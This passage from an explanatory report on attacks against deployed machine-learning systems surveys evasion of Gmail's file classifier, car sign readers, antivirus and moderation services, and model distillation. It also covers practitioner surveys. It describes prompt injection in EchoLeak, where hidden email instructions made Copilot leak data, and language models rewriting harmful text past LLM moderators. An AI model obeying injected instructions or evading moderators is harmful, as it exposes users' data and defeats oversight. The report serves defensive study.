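That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a keen customer could easily reach. A per-account limit would probably have stopped very little unless it was low enough to annoy ordinary users.

Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts, where it found shared payment methods, synchronised timing and many similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns and shares technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened checks on the account types that attackers most often misused,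 such as those for education and security research. It is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation, but gives no results.

These measures have limits too. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers, who replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest of the three, even though Anthropic detected it while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

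All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company competes with the three it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls on AI chips. Its post contains no data that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts, and no estimate of how many campaigns it missed or how many honest customers it wrongly suspected. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had responded publicly when the article appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. That claim makes the general pattern more believable, but it comes from another competitor and does not confirm Anthropic's figures.

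If the account is broadly right, checking customers' identities and analysing their traffic matter far more against this kind of theft than anything in an open-source toolkit. The antivirus company should still hide its filter's exact scores from customers who don't need them, because this takes almost no effort. It should also watch for groups of accounts that submit many slight variations of the same file, since whoever controls them may be copying the filter or trying to evade it.

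## Tests on systems in commercial use

A classifier in a commercial product usually works alongside other software. The antivirus company's filter might also check file names and look for signatures (byte patterns from known malware). An attack that beats the classifier may still fail against the rest of the product. But one model's mistake can also switch off a protection elsewhere. Testers therefore need to distinguish **model-level success**, in which a model gives a wrong answer, from **system-level success**, in which the attacker gets what they wanted from the whole product.

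### Sending malware to the wrong scanner in Gmail

Gmail checks attachments in stages, because running its most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive. A quick check looks for signatures. If it finds none, other software identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. Magika, a neural network that Google has also released publicly, does part of this sorting. It reads only three 512-byte blocks of each file, from the start, middle and end.

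Magika does not judge whether a file is malicious, but it can weaken detection by sending files to the wrong scanner. In an invented example, the PDF scanner catches 95 per cent of the malicious PDFs sent to it, and the scanner for Windows programs catches 5 per cent of those sent to it. If an attacker gets 90 per cent of malicious PDFs sent to the Windows scanner, Gmail would catch only 14 per cent overall (0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 5). The PDF scanner would still score 95 per cent in its own tests, so those tests would not reveal the failure.

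In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness with the Gmail team's permission. The public version of Magika had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so the researchers could carry out a white-box attack on part of a commercial system. Magika's developers had warned that they had not designed it to resist attacks, but Google used it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools.

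The researchers first altered files without requiring that they still open. They used 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types, and found that changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90 per cent of them. They then tested seven common types, including PDFs and Word documents, and changed only parts of a file that programs ignore, such as comments. Reaching a 90 per cent success rate then took 13 bytes.

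The researchers prepared one malicious PDF to test whether the method could get malware through Gmail. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so the signature check was unlikely to stop it. They removed the .pdf extension because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. They also altered the file to get past older tools for identifying file types. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, but on some other systems the victim might have to restore the extension first.

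The attack got past the whole system in only one reported case, under favourable conditions. The researchers give no result for sending the same PDF unaltered, so it is unclear how likely the PDF scanner was to catch it. The 90 per cent figure is the success rate for misleading Magika, and the rate for getting malware into an inbox could be much lower.

### The defence Google deployed

To test whether secret parameters would protect Magika, the researchers retrained it from a different random starting point and kept the new version hidden from the attacker. Attacks built on a single substitute model then worked only 35 per cent of the time with ten changed bytes. But an attacker could also train several substitutes on similar files and look for changes that worked against all of them. As the number of substitutes grew, this attack became almost as effective as a white-box one. Secretly changing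 which parts of a file Magika reads also failed against an attacker with enough substitutes.

Adversarial training against changes of up to ten bytes lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against 15 lowered it to below 90. An attacker who changed more bytes than the model had been trained against still succeeded almost every time.

The defence Google deployed borrows from AES, a standard encryption method. It splits the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16, scrambles each block with a secret key and passes the result to a model trained on files scrambled in the same way. AES normally repeats the scrambling over many rounds, but Google uses only one because accuracy fell sharply as the researchers added rounds. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

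An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but these learn from differently scrambled bytes and so approximate Google's model poorly. The table compares the main results.

| Version of Magika | Bytes changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Public, files need not open | 5 | 90% |
| Public, files must still open | 13 | 90% |
| Secretly retrained, one substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Secret key, 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

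The last attacker did worse than the one before, despite having far more substitutes and being able to change five times as many bytes. Some of the 20 per cent may not be due to the attack, since changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes.

The defence depends on the key staying secret. An attacker who obtained the key and the parameters could still succeed, and so might one who sent Gmail a very large number of test files. The figures come from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, and outsiders cannot repeat the test on a private model. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that attackers would do better to look for a weakness elsewhere in Gmail, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. They also present this as a case where a real attacker would have had reason to use gradients, which is disputed.

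### Stickers on traffic signs

Many cars use a camera to read traffic signs and display them to the driver. Researchers have designed stickers that make a model overlook a sign, but have mostly tested them on academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods on four recent car models from brands popular in the American market.

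The cars' software is closed, so the researchers designed the stickers to fool public models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They used two public models with each method, which gave six designs for each sign. Two of the cars could recognise STOP signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limits (one car did both), which made 30 combinations of design and car function. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

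Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, giving an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between models.

Both successes were against the same car's STOP-sign function, which failed in all three runs with each design. One design used a method that had transferred only 18.9 per cent of the time in its original paper. A car can therefore be vulnerable even when the average attack success rate across products is low, and the method's low score on academic models did not predict this failure.

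None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Poor copies are unlikely to explain the low success rate, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, when tested on the same models. But they ran each combination only three times, and a sticker that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight.

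The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the researchers tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

The cars' memory may explain part of the gap. In a separate test, the researchers showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars remember a sign until they have passed it, so an attempt to hide it fails if the car recognizes it even once.

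Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects and gets ten independent looks at a STOP sign. A sticker that hides the sign from the model 90 per cent of the time has to work at every look, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Memory helps the attacker if the goal is to make the car see a sign that isn't real. A poster that fools the model at 10 per cent of looks has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 65 per cent, of working at least once in ten looks.

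More generally, if the attack's success rates at the m looks are s₁, s₂, … s_m, then

chance of hiding a real sign = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_m)

The number of looks a car gets at a sign depends on its speed, the distance from which it can read the sign and the time it needs to memorise it. A car travelling at 25 mph that can read a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to memorise it gets about five looks.

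A sticker that works in one video frame will probably work in the next, so a car's successive looks at a sign are not independent. This makes hiding a sign easier, and planting a false one harder, than the formula implies. Distance also matters, because a sticker that always works beyond 15 metres but never closer would have an average success rate of 50 per cent over a 30-metre approach, yet the car would always see the sign once it came within 15 metres.

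Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to outdoor measurements of white-box attacks on public models. The table gives the results for hiding STOP signs.

| Method | Average success across distances | Calculated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB can also plant false signs. On average, it succeeded at this only about a third as often as at hiding signs, but its calculated success rate with memory was 87.6 per cent. Comparing only the averages would make hiding signs look like the greater danger. The researchers did not check the calculated rate by testing false signs on the four cars.

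Memory cannot explain all the results on the cars either. The car on which two of the designs worked had this kind of memory, while every attack failed on the only car without it. The manufacturers do not publish enough about their systems for outsiders to work out why.

### Antivirus products

Researchers often develop malware attacks on a public classifier too, then try the altered files on commercial products. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five attack tools on two large collections of Windows malware. Of the files that the research classifier EMBER originally detected, 98.35 per cent in one collection and 92.20 per cent in the other evaded it once altered. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they tested resisted the attacks well.

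These results call for caution because the researchers used the products through VirusTotal, where settings may differ from those that customers get, and did not check that the altered files still worked as malware. However, the results fit earlier ones, including a test the researchers cite of one of the tools, AMG. In that test, AMG evaded EMBER 53.84 per cent of the time but commercial products only 2.31 per cent of the time on average.

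*PhantomCall* (2026) reports a larger gap between models and products. The attack adds harmless functions to a malicious program, which changes the pattern of calls between functions that some classifiers examine. In tests, the altered files mostly kept their malicious behaviour. The researchers scanned 5,029 of them with each of four antivirus products.

| Target | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Three research classifiers | 85–100% |
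| Microsoft Defender | 18.34% |
| Norton | 17.12% |
| Bitdefender | 14.28% |
| ClamAV | 74.31% |

ClamAV relies on signatures alone, and the attack overwrites some of the bytes those signatures match. The researchers think the other products did better because they combine several kinds of detection, including behavioural analysis. Behavioural analysis probably contributed little here, because the test scanned files without running them. A more likely reason is that the attack leaves most of the malware unchanged, including text and lists of system functions that the products may recognise.

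These attacks were designed to beat research classifiers. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fitted an attack to each of 11 antivirus products, with an average success rate of 83.78 per cent. They scanned many altered copies of malicious files with each product and used its verdicts to train a substitute model. The substitute predicted which small parts of a new file the product's verdict depended on. For about 93 per cent of the files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes.

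The attack worked even though the products hid their scores and returned only a verdict. Collecting the training data took about 67 scans and two seconds per file. Updates to the products also gave little protection, since the substitutes' agreement with them fell by only 1.59 per cent over seven months.

This test also covered only scans of files that were not running, with no limit on the number of scans. Behavioural analysis might catch some of the files later, and a product that sends suspicious files to its maker could reveal the testing. But an attacker who buys an ordinary antivirus product can scan files on their own computer, where a limit on scans may be hard to enforce.

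The studies used different files and products, so their success rates can't be compared precisely. Still, the 14 to 18 per cent in the *PhantomCall* test is best read as the success rate of an attack built for a different target. It is little guide to how well the antivirus company's filter would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

### Matching faces

Amazon's CompareFaces service scores how likely two photographs are to show the same person, and each customer sets the minimum score it will accept as a match. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) created artificial faces that the service matched to a chosen person but that looked to humans like someone else, often of another gender or race. After a larger, one-time set of comparisons, they needed 100 scores for each chosen person.

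At the default threshold of 0.8, the best version of the attack succeeded 93.87 per cent of the time. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest success rate in the same tests was 13.70 per cent, although it reached 41 per cent on another set of photographs. The model was the same at both thresholds, so the customer's choice of threshold greatly affected the risk, but a stricter threshold also rejects more honest users.

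On that second set of photographs, attacks that used the service's scores succeeded 92 to 99 per cent of the time at the default threshold, compared with 22 to 63 per cent for attacks built without querying the service. As with the antivirus products, a test that uses only attacks developed elsewhere can make a product look much safer than it is.

Kim and colleagues then tried the method on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, which award a badge to users who pass a live face check. They made profile pictures of invented people that matched their own faces, took the live check as themselves and received badges. The live check did not prevent this because a real person was in front of the camera and only the profile picture was fake. The attack was only partly effective on Tinder. These demonstrations show that such a fraud is possible, but not how often it would work.

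### Moderating pictures and text

Someone who wants to post a banned picture can use much simpler methods. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested image-moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI with ordinary edits that required no knowledge of the models. They made about 600,000 queries, most to OpenAI's free service. The table covers 1,000 pornographic images and, for each service, counts only those it flagged before the edit. The researchers limited how much the black and white specks could change the image's structure.

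| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Black and white specks | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Amazon's service was more robust than OpenAI's to greyscale but less robust to inverted colours, so their ranking depended on which change was tested. Results also varied with the content: inverting the colours worked on 34.66 per cent of flagged images in a different collection of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, about four times OpenAI's rate in the table.

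The measured risk can depend as much on the attacker's model as on the moderator. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) describes tests in which one language model repeatedly rewrote harmful text to get it past another that acted as moderator. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest moderator in the main tests, but attacks on it succeeded 73.0 per cent of the time when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting. The rate was 39.9 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 12.29 per cent with GPT-5.5, which usually refused, gave a warning or wrote something acceptable. A company that tested its moderator with GPT-5.5 alone could badly underestimate the risk from attackers who use a more compliant model.

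Alecci and colleagues advise platforms to treat a moderation service as one layer among several. A second layer helps less if it fails on the same pictures as the first. Suppose a platform checked every picture with both Google's and OpenAI's services and blocked any that either one flagged. If the specks got past each service independently, about 10 per cent of altered pictures would get past both (0.3168 × 0.3037). If the services tended to fail on the same pictures, the figure could be as high as 30 per cent. To find out, the platform would have to send the same altered pictures to both services and count those that neither one blocked.

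## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Tests on commercial products show which attacks are possible, but attackers' real activity is harder to document, because researchers carried out many of the best-known attacks and a criminal who gets malware past a filter has no reason to announce it.

### What MITRE ATLAS case studies record

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS describes an attack by its tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage (such as gaining access to a model), and its techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. Its case studies use these terms to describe particular attacks step by step, and security teams also use them for planning.

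Some case studies describe malicious incidents, and others describe exercises in which researchers or a company's own staff attack a system to test it. The malicious incidents include the poisoning of VirusTotal with altered ransomware samples and the corruption of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist posts. Dark Reading's *Machine Learning in 2022* lists both as actual attacks and separates them from researchers' evasion of malware detectors.

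In 2023, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposed real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. They counted an event as real only if it happened outside academia and somebody intended harm.

| Case | Who was behind it | What limits it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus product evaded with text from its list of safe programs | Researchers | They reported it, and the company responded |
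| Proofpoint's spam filter copied, then evaded | Researchers | Other parts of the filtering system still worked |
| Translation service copied | Academics | They copied one language pair out of thousands |
| Printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academics | The patch itself attracts attention |
| Sound that fools voice identification | Academics | It seems to need a known room and a set distance |
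| Face recognition company's code and data left exposed online | Nobody known | It made an attack possible, but none is on record |
| Face check at a Chinese government tax office | Criminals | None: they obtained $77 million |
| Bing accused of copying Google's search results | A competitor | Microsoft denied it, and copying needed no machine learning |

Only the tax fraud had both a clear criminal purpose and a known loss. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate other people, then submitted false invoices in those people's names.

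However, one in eight is not a fair estimate of the share of ATLAS cases that are malicious, because Raff and colleagues added some well-known academic papers to the list and left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay. Those exclusions removed the simplest attacks, which may also be the most common.

### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

PGD and most other strong laboratory attacks on classifiers calculate gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals rarely need to, because they choose the least expensive method that works and guessing often does. The team included staff from Meta and Norton as well as academics.

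A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures at the time, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Those numbers are weak evidence by themselves, because a reporter could describe an evasion attack without using either term.

Their main evidence came from a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages aimed at the 40 most imitated sites and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the classifiers. The table shows the methods used on these pages, some of which used more than one.

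| Method | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Changed the background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

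Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires any knowledge of the model.

The study is stronger evidence that simple methods work than that attackers don't use sophisticated ones. The researchers chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could easily have missed changes too small to see. They also looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain. A highly successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot be sure how anyone made a given page without asking the attacker. In the slides for their 2023 talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

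### Why a deployed system is harder to query

Black-box attacks usually need many answers from the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe why those are hard to get from Facebook's system for blocking spam, which has four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts, so it tends to stop anyone who sends many queries quickly.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
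4. The application layer examines the content itself, and contains the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack.

Spammers typically can't tell which layer blocked them. The system may also respond differently to the same post each time, or delay its response. An attack that depends on comparing thousands of immediate answers would therefore be difficult even if the classifier were weak.

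Outsiders have even less access to network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) calls white-box access to these detectors highly unrealistic because they are internal systems that outsiders cannot query. The paper uses gradient attacks in its tests anyway, on the grounds that a detector that survives them would do even better in practice. That is reasonable only if real intruders keep their changes as small as the ones in the tests.

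Antivirus software has much less of this protection, as Yang and colleagues' attacks on 11 products showed.

A phishing contest in 2021 showed that the number of queries can also be a poor measure of effort. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four entrants beat every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team had two people and submitted its last entry on day 42, although it spent part of that time waiting to see how its rivals did. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated its attack, so it may have done the least work.

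### When a robust model is worth paying for

Raff and colleagues use a simple cost model to argue that most organisations should try other controls before robust training. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that robust training gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Suppose every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The average costs per input are then

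ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The two are equal when

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this reduces to z = pA. With an ordinary accuracy of 95 per cent and attacks making up 1 per cent of inputs, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

Robust image classifiers lose much more accuracy than that, an average of 8.5 points in Bunzel's comparison on ImageNet. At the same starting accuracy, attacks would have to make up about 9 per cent of inputs for robust training to prevent as many mistakes as it adds. If they made up 1 per cent, a successful attack would have to do about ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to justify robust training, and at 0.1 per cent, about 100 times as much.

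The calculation favours robust training because real robust models fail against many attacks, and it leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, while Wang, Li and colleagues cite a far lower range of 3 to 30 times. With either range, an organisation that faces few attacks has little reason to pay for robust training.

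The weak point is p, because few organisations know it and it can change suddenly. If somebody publishes a way past a filter, other attackers will copy it. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of predictions by hand to set an upper limit on p. For example, if staff checked 3,000 predictions and found no attacks, they could be 95 per cent confident that p was below 0.1 per cent, provided they could recognise an attack.

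### Other controls first

The same paper calls white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do the same harm. A person who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of the scan. A malware author can disguise a program's contents with widely available "packing" software, without using any machine learning.

Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar comparison with cryptography, where breaking into a computer is usually easier than breaking the mathematics. A model that could be copied through careful queries is at greater risk from a hacker who steals the file. According to the post, this is no reason to ignore model security.

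Raff and colleagues think evasion by attackers with partial or no inside knowledge is realistic, but they would usually start with controls around the model. An organisation can require a payment card before giving access, add rules written by people, or change the model often enough that an attack soon stops working. For poisoning, they suggest digitally signing each training example and its label, which would reveal later tampering. Signing would do little for the antivirus company in the earlier examples, because an attacker can submit a misleading file before anyone signs it.

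They make exceptions for governments, banks and other organisations that offer attackers a high reward, and for companies that supply models for customers to build into their own systems. Cylance also belongs among the exceptions, because they describe robust machine learning as one of the only viable defences for antivirus companies, which sell their products to home users and so give attackers a copy to study. They also expect attacks on models to become the easiest option eventually if companies improve everything else, and recommend planning for that.

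### How well the argument has aged

Later evidence has weakened two claims behind the case for waiting. In 2023, Raff and colleagues called poisoning unrealistic, partly because an attacker who had to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Souly and colleagues have since planted a backdoor with 250 documents, regardless of the model's size. Raff and colleagues also questioned why anyone would steal a model instead of building one. Anthropic now accuses three competitors of copying Claude's abilities through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

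Automation may matter more than either. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that adversarial examples were not a priority for economic reasons. He thought the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious pattern, rather than finding an altered input. AI coding agents now do much of this engineering. In 2025, agents were already breaking some published defences for a few dollars an attempt.

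An attacker also doesn't have to calculate gradients to benefit from research that uses them. In an appendix to their Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues answer the argument about real attackers by noting that someone could make random changes to a file, measure the effect and keep the best ones. This is the same search with a less efficient way of choosing each change, and a computer can run it unattended.

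Automation that makes attacks on models easier does not necessarily make criminals prefer them, because agents can also write phishing pages and look for ordinary software flaws. If every method takes a tenth of the effort it did before, the easiest one is still the easiest, but more people can carry out the others.

### Prompt injection in real products

The dispute about gradients matters less for language models, since anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection. The public record also differs, because software vendors have begun to give prompt injection weaknesses CVE numbers, the identifiers the security industry uses to track flaws.

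The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a customer's emails and documents. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering an employee's question, the instructions could make it put confidential information into a web address controlled by the attacker. The employee's browser would then load the address without a click, sending the information to the attacker. The attack also got past a Microsoft filter designed to detect prompt injections.

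Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not evidence that anyone used the flaw to commit a crime. The fix is also limited, because a vendor can close the route by which information leaves a product, but the model may still obey later injected instructions.

The earlier attack on Proofpoint's spam filter also received a CVE number. These numbers show that somebody found and reported a flaw, but not how often attackers used it.

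The malware samples that Check Point Research and SentinelLABS found are better evidence that real attackers have tried prompt injection, but not that it worked.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of one of the company's AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the sequence of events, based on the company's incident report.

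| Date | What happened | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool he had found through a search engine | No |
| September | A fake employer contacted a second engineer, who was later asked to download a coding test containing malware | No |
| 20 October | The attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems | Yes |
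| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals | No |

Binance had noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were. On the last day, they emptied five internet-connected wallets of one currency, XRP, within four minutes before moving on to others.

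In its first statement, on 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no sign that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need the keys, because they had gained access to a service that could submit withdrawals.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the new element in the Binance hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He said "None of it required a model" about the other steps, which included an overly broad permission to deploy software. His main advice is the conventional practice of running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer.

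Constantin's account doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool, and the right defence depends on that. If they planted instructions in content the tool processed, this was a prompt injection, and the defences against injection are relevant. If they typed requests on the engineer's computer, the tool may have worked as designed, handling the requests as an employee's, and there would have been no injected instructions for a guardrail to detect. Either way, Binance could have reduced the danger by limiting which systems the tool could reach from one engineer's account.

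It is also unclear whether the attackers needed the AI tool. They already controlled a computer inside the company and might have reached the other two by ordinary means, perhaps more slowly. Calling this a $6.3 billion attack on AI would therefore be misleading, but leaving it out of a list of AI incidents would hide the step that companies with similar tools most need to check.

### What incident counts leave out

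Databases contain only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to report, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. Suppose criminals got past a company's filters 1,000 times with crude tricks and 1,000 times with carefully calculated changes. If staff noticed 20 per cent of the crude attacks and 1 per cent of the careful ones, the company would record 200 of the first and 10 of the second. An analyst with only those records would conclude that crude tricks were 20 times as common.

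Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that to report running malware during a fake job interview, an employee would have to admit to looking for another job on a company laptop. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone for this. He says he has no information that anyone at Binance delayed a report for this reason.

Even a complete list of successful attacks would not give a rate, which also requires the number of attempts or of systems at risk. A hundred successes would be alarming in 200 attempts but reassuring in ten million. Similarly, searches of web pages can show how many hidden instructions people have planted, including jokes and researchers' experiments, but not how many AI agents read and obeyed them.

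Many people who publish incidents have a commercial interest in them. Segal's company makes software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, and the Binance attackers used a video interview. The same caution applies to Anthropic's claims about distillation. A company that has lost money may prefer blaming a sophisticated attacker to admitting that it forgot to restrict a permission. These motives don't make the accounts false, and often nobody else has the evidence, but they affect which incidents become public and which details get the most attention.

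The antivirus company can collect better figures on attacks against its own filter. Its staff could regularly pick a random sample of files that the filter passed, including some it rated safe with high confidence, and run them on an isolated machine. The company would know how many files it had checked, so it could estimate how often malware gets through. It could then examine any malware it found to see whether someone had altered the files to fool the filter.

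## What practitioners report

Companies don't publish all the attacks they see on their systems, so researchers in four studies from 2020 to 2024 also asked the people who build and protect models what they feared, what had happened to them and what they had done about it. Most of the answers concern classifiers and forecasting models, not chatbots.

### Many fears, few confirmed attacks

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each one they spoke to a model developer and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Only five of the 28 had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Most of the organisations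 were in sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking and government, and ten worked in cybersecurity, so one would expect the sample to be ahead of other companies.

When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples (evasion). Open-source toolkits have nearly the opposite emphasis, concentrating on evasion. A model trained in the ordinary way has no built-in protection against attacks, whichever framework its developer uses, but many security analysts assumed that models built with TensorFlow or PyTorch would resist them because large companies had developed those frameworks.

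For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously. Asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, 24 respondents (17.3 per cent) said yes.

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other security incidents, such as crypto-mining on company computers | 4 |
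| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6 per cent of the sample, described an attack on machine learning. Two of the three evasion reports were about image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Without those two, the figure is about 2 per cent. In one of the poisoning cases, people employed by a partner to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

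The researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), so their respondents may have known more about these attacks than most practitioners do.

### Why teams leave models undefended

The best source on the reasons for this is *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), for which Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork and did not mention security in the advertisement, which made it less likely that only people interested in the subject would apply. Only one participant had implemented a defence, and none monitored their models for attacks. The sample is too small to show how common each reason is, but the same few came up repeatedly.

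**Missing knowledge.** Nearly half of Mink and colleagues' participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning. They mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required, which rarely included attacks on models. They found research papers hard to follow, and podcasts and blogs covered attacks more than defences. Several participants said they would look for a ready-made software package if they needed a defence, but none of them knew of one, although IBM had released ART in 2018. In an earlier interview study, summarised in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24 per cent had not heard of any of the four attack types mentioned.

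**Low perceived risk.** Some participants misjudged their exposure. One, whose company let outsiders query its models, thought that evasion would require breaking into the company's internal systems. Others may have been right that they had little to fear. In the 2022 survey, respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that no outsider could reach the training data, and those who dismissed model theft most often said that it made no sense for their application. If they are right, their companies have little reason to pay for a defence.

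**Lost accuracy.** A participant who made forecasts for government finance said a less accurate model would lose a bank money, so the bank would not accept it and the security staff would have to adapt. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. Robust image classifiers do lose accuracy, so concern about this is reasonable.

**Unclear ownership.** Often one team collected the data, another trained the model and a third handled security. Data scientists did not know what checks the data had been through, and some had never worked with the security team. When asked about defending the model, one data scientist said, "It's not my problem, actually". This division makes it especially hard to defend against a backdoor, because the poisoned data and its effects turn up in different teams' work.

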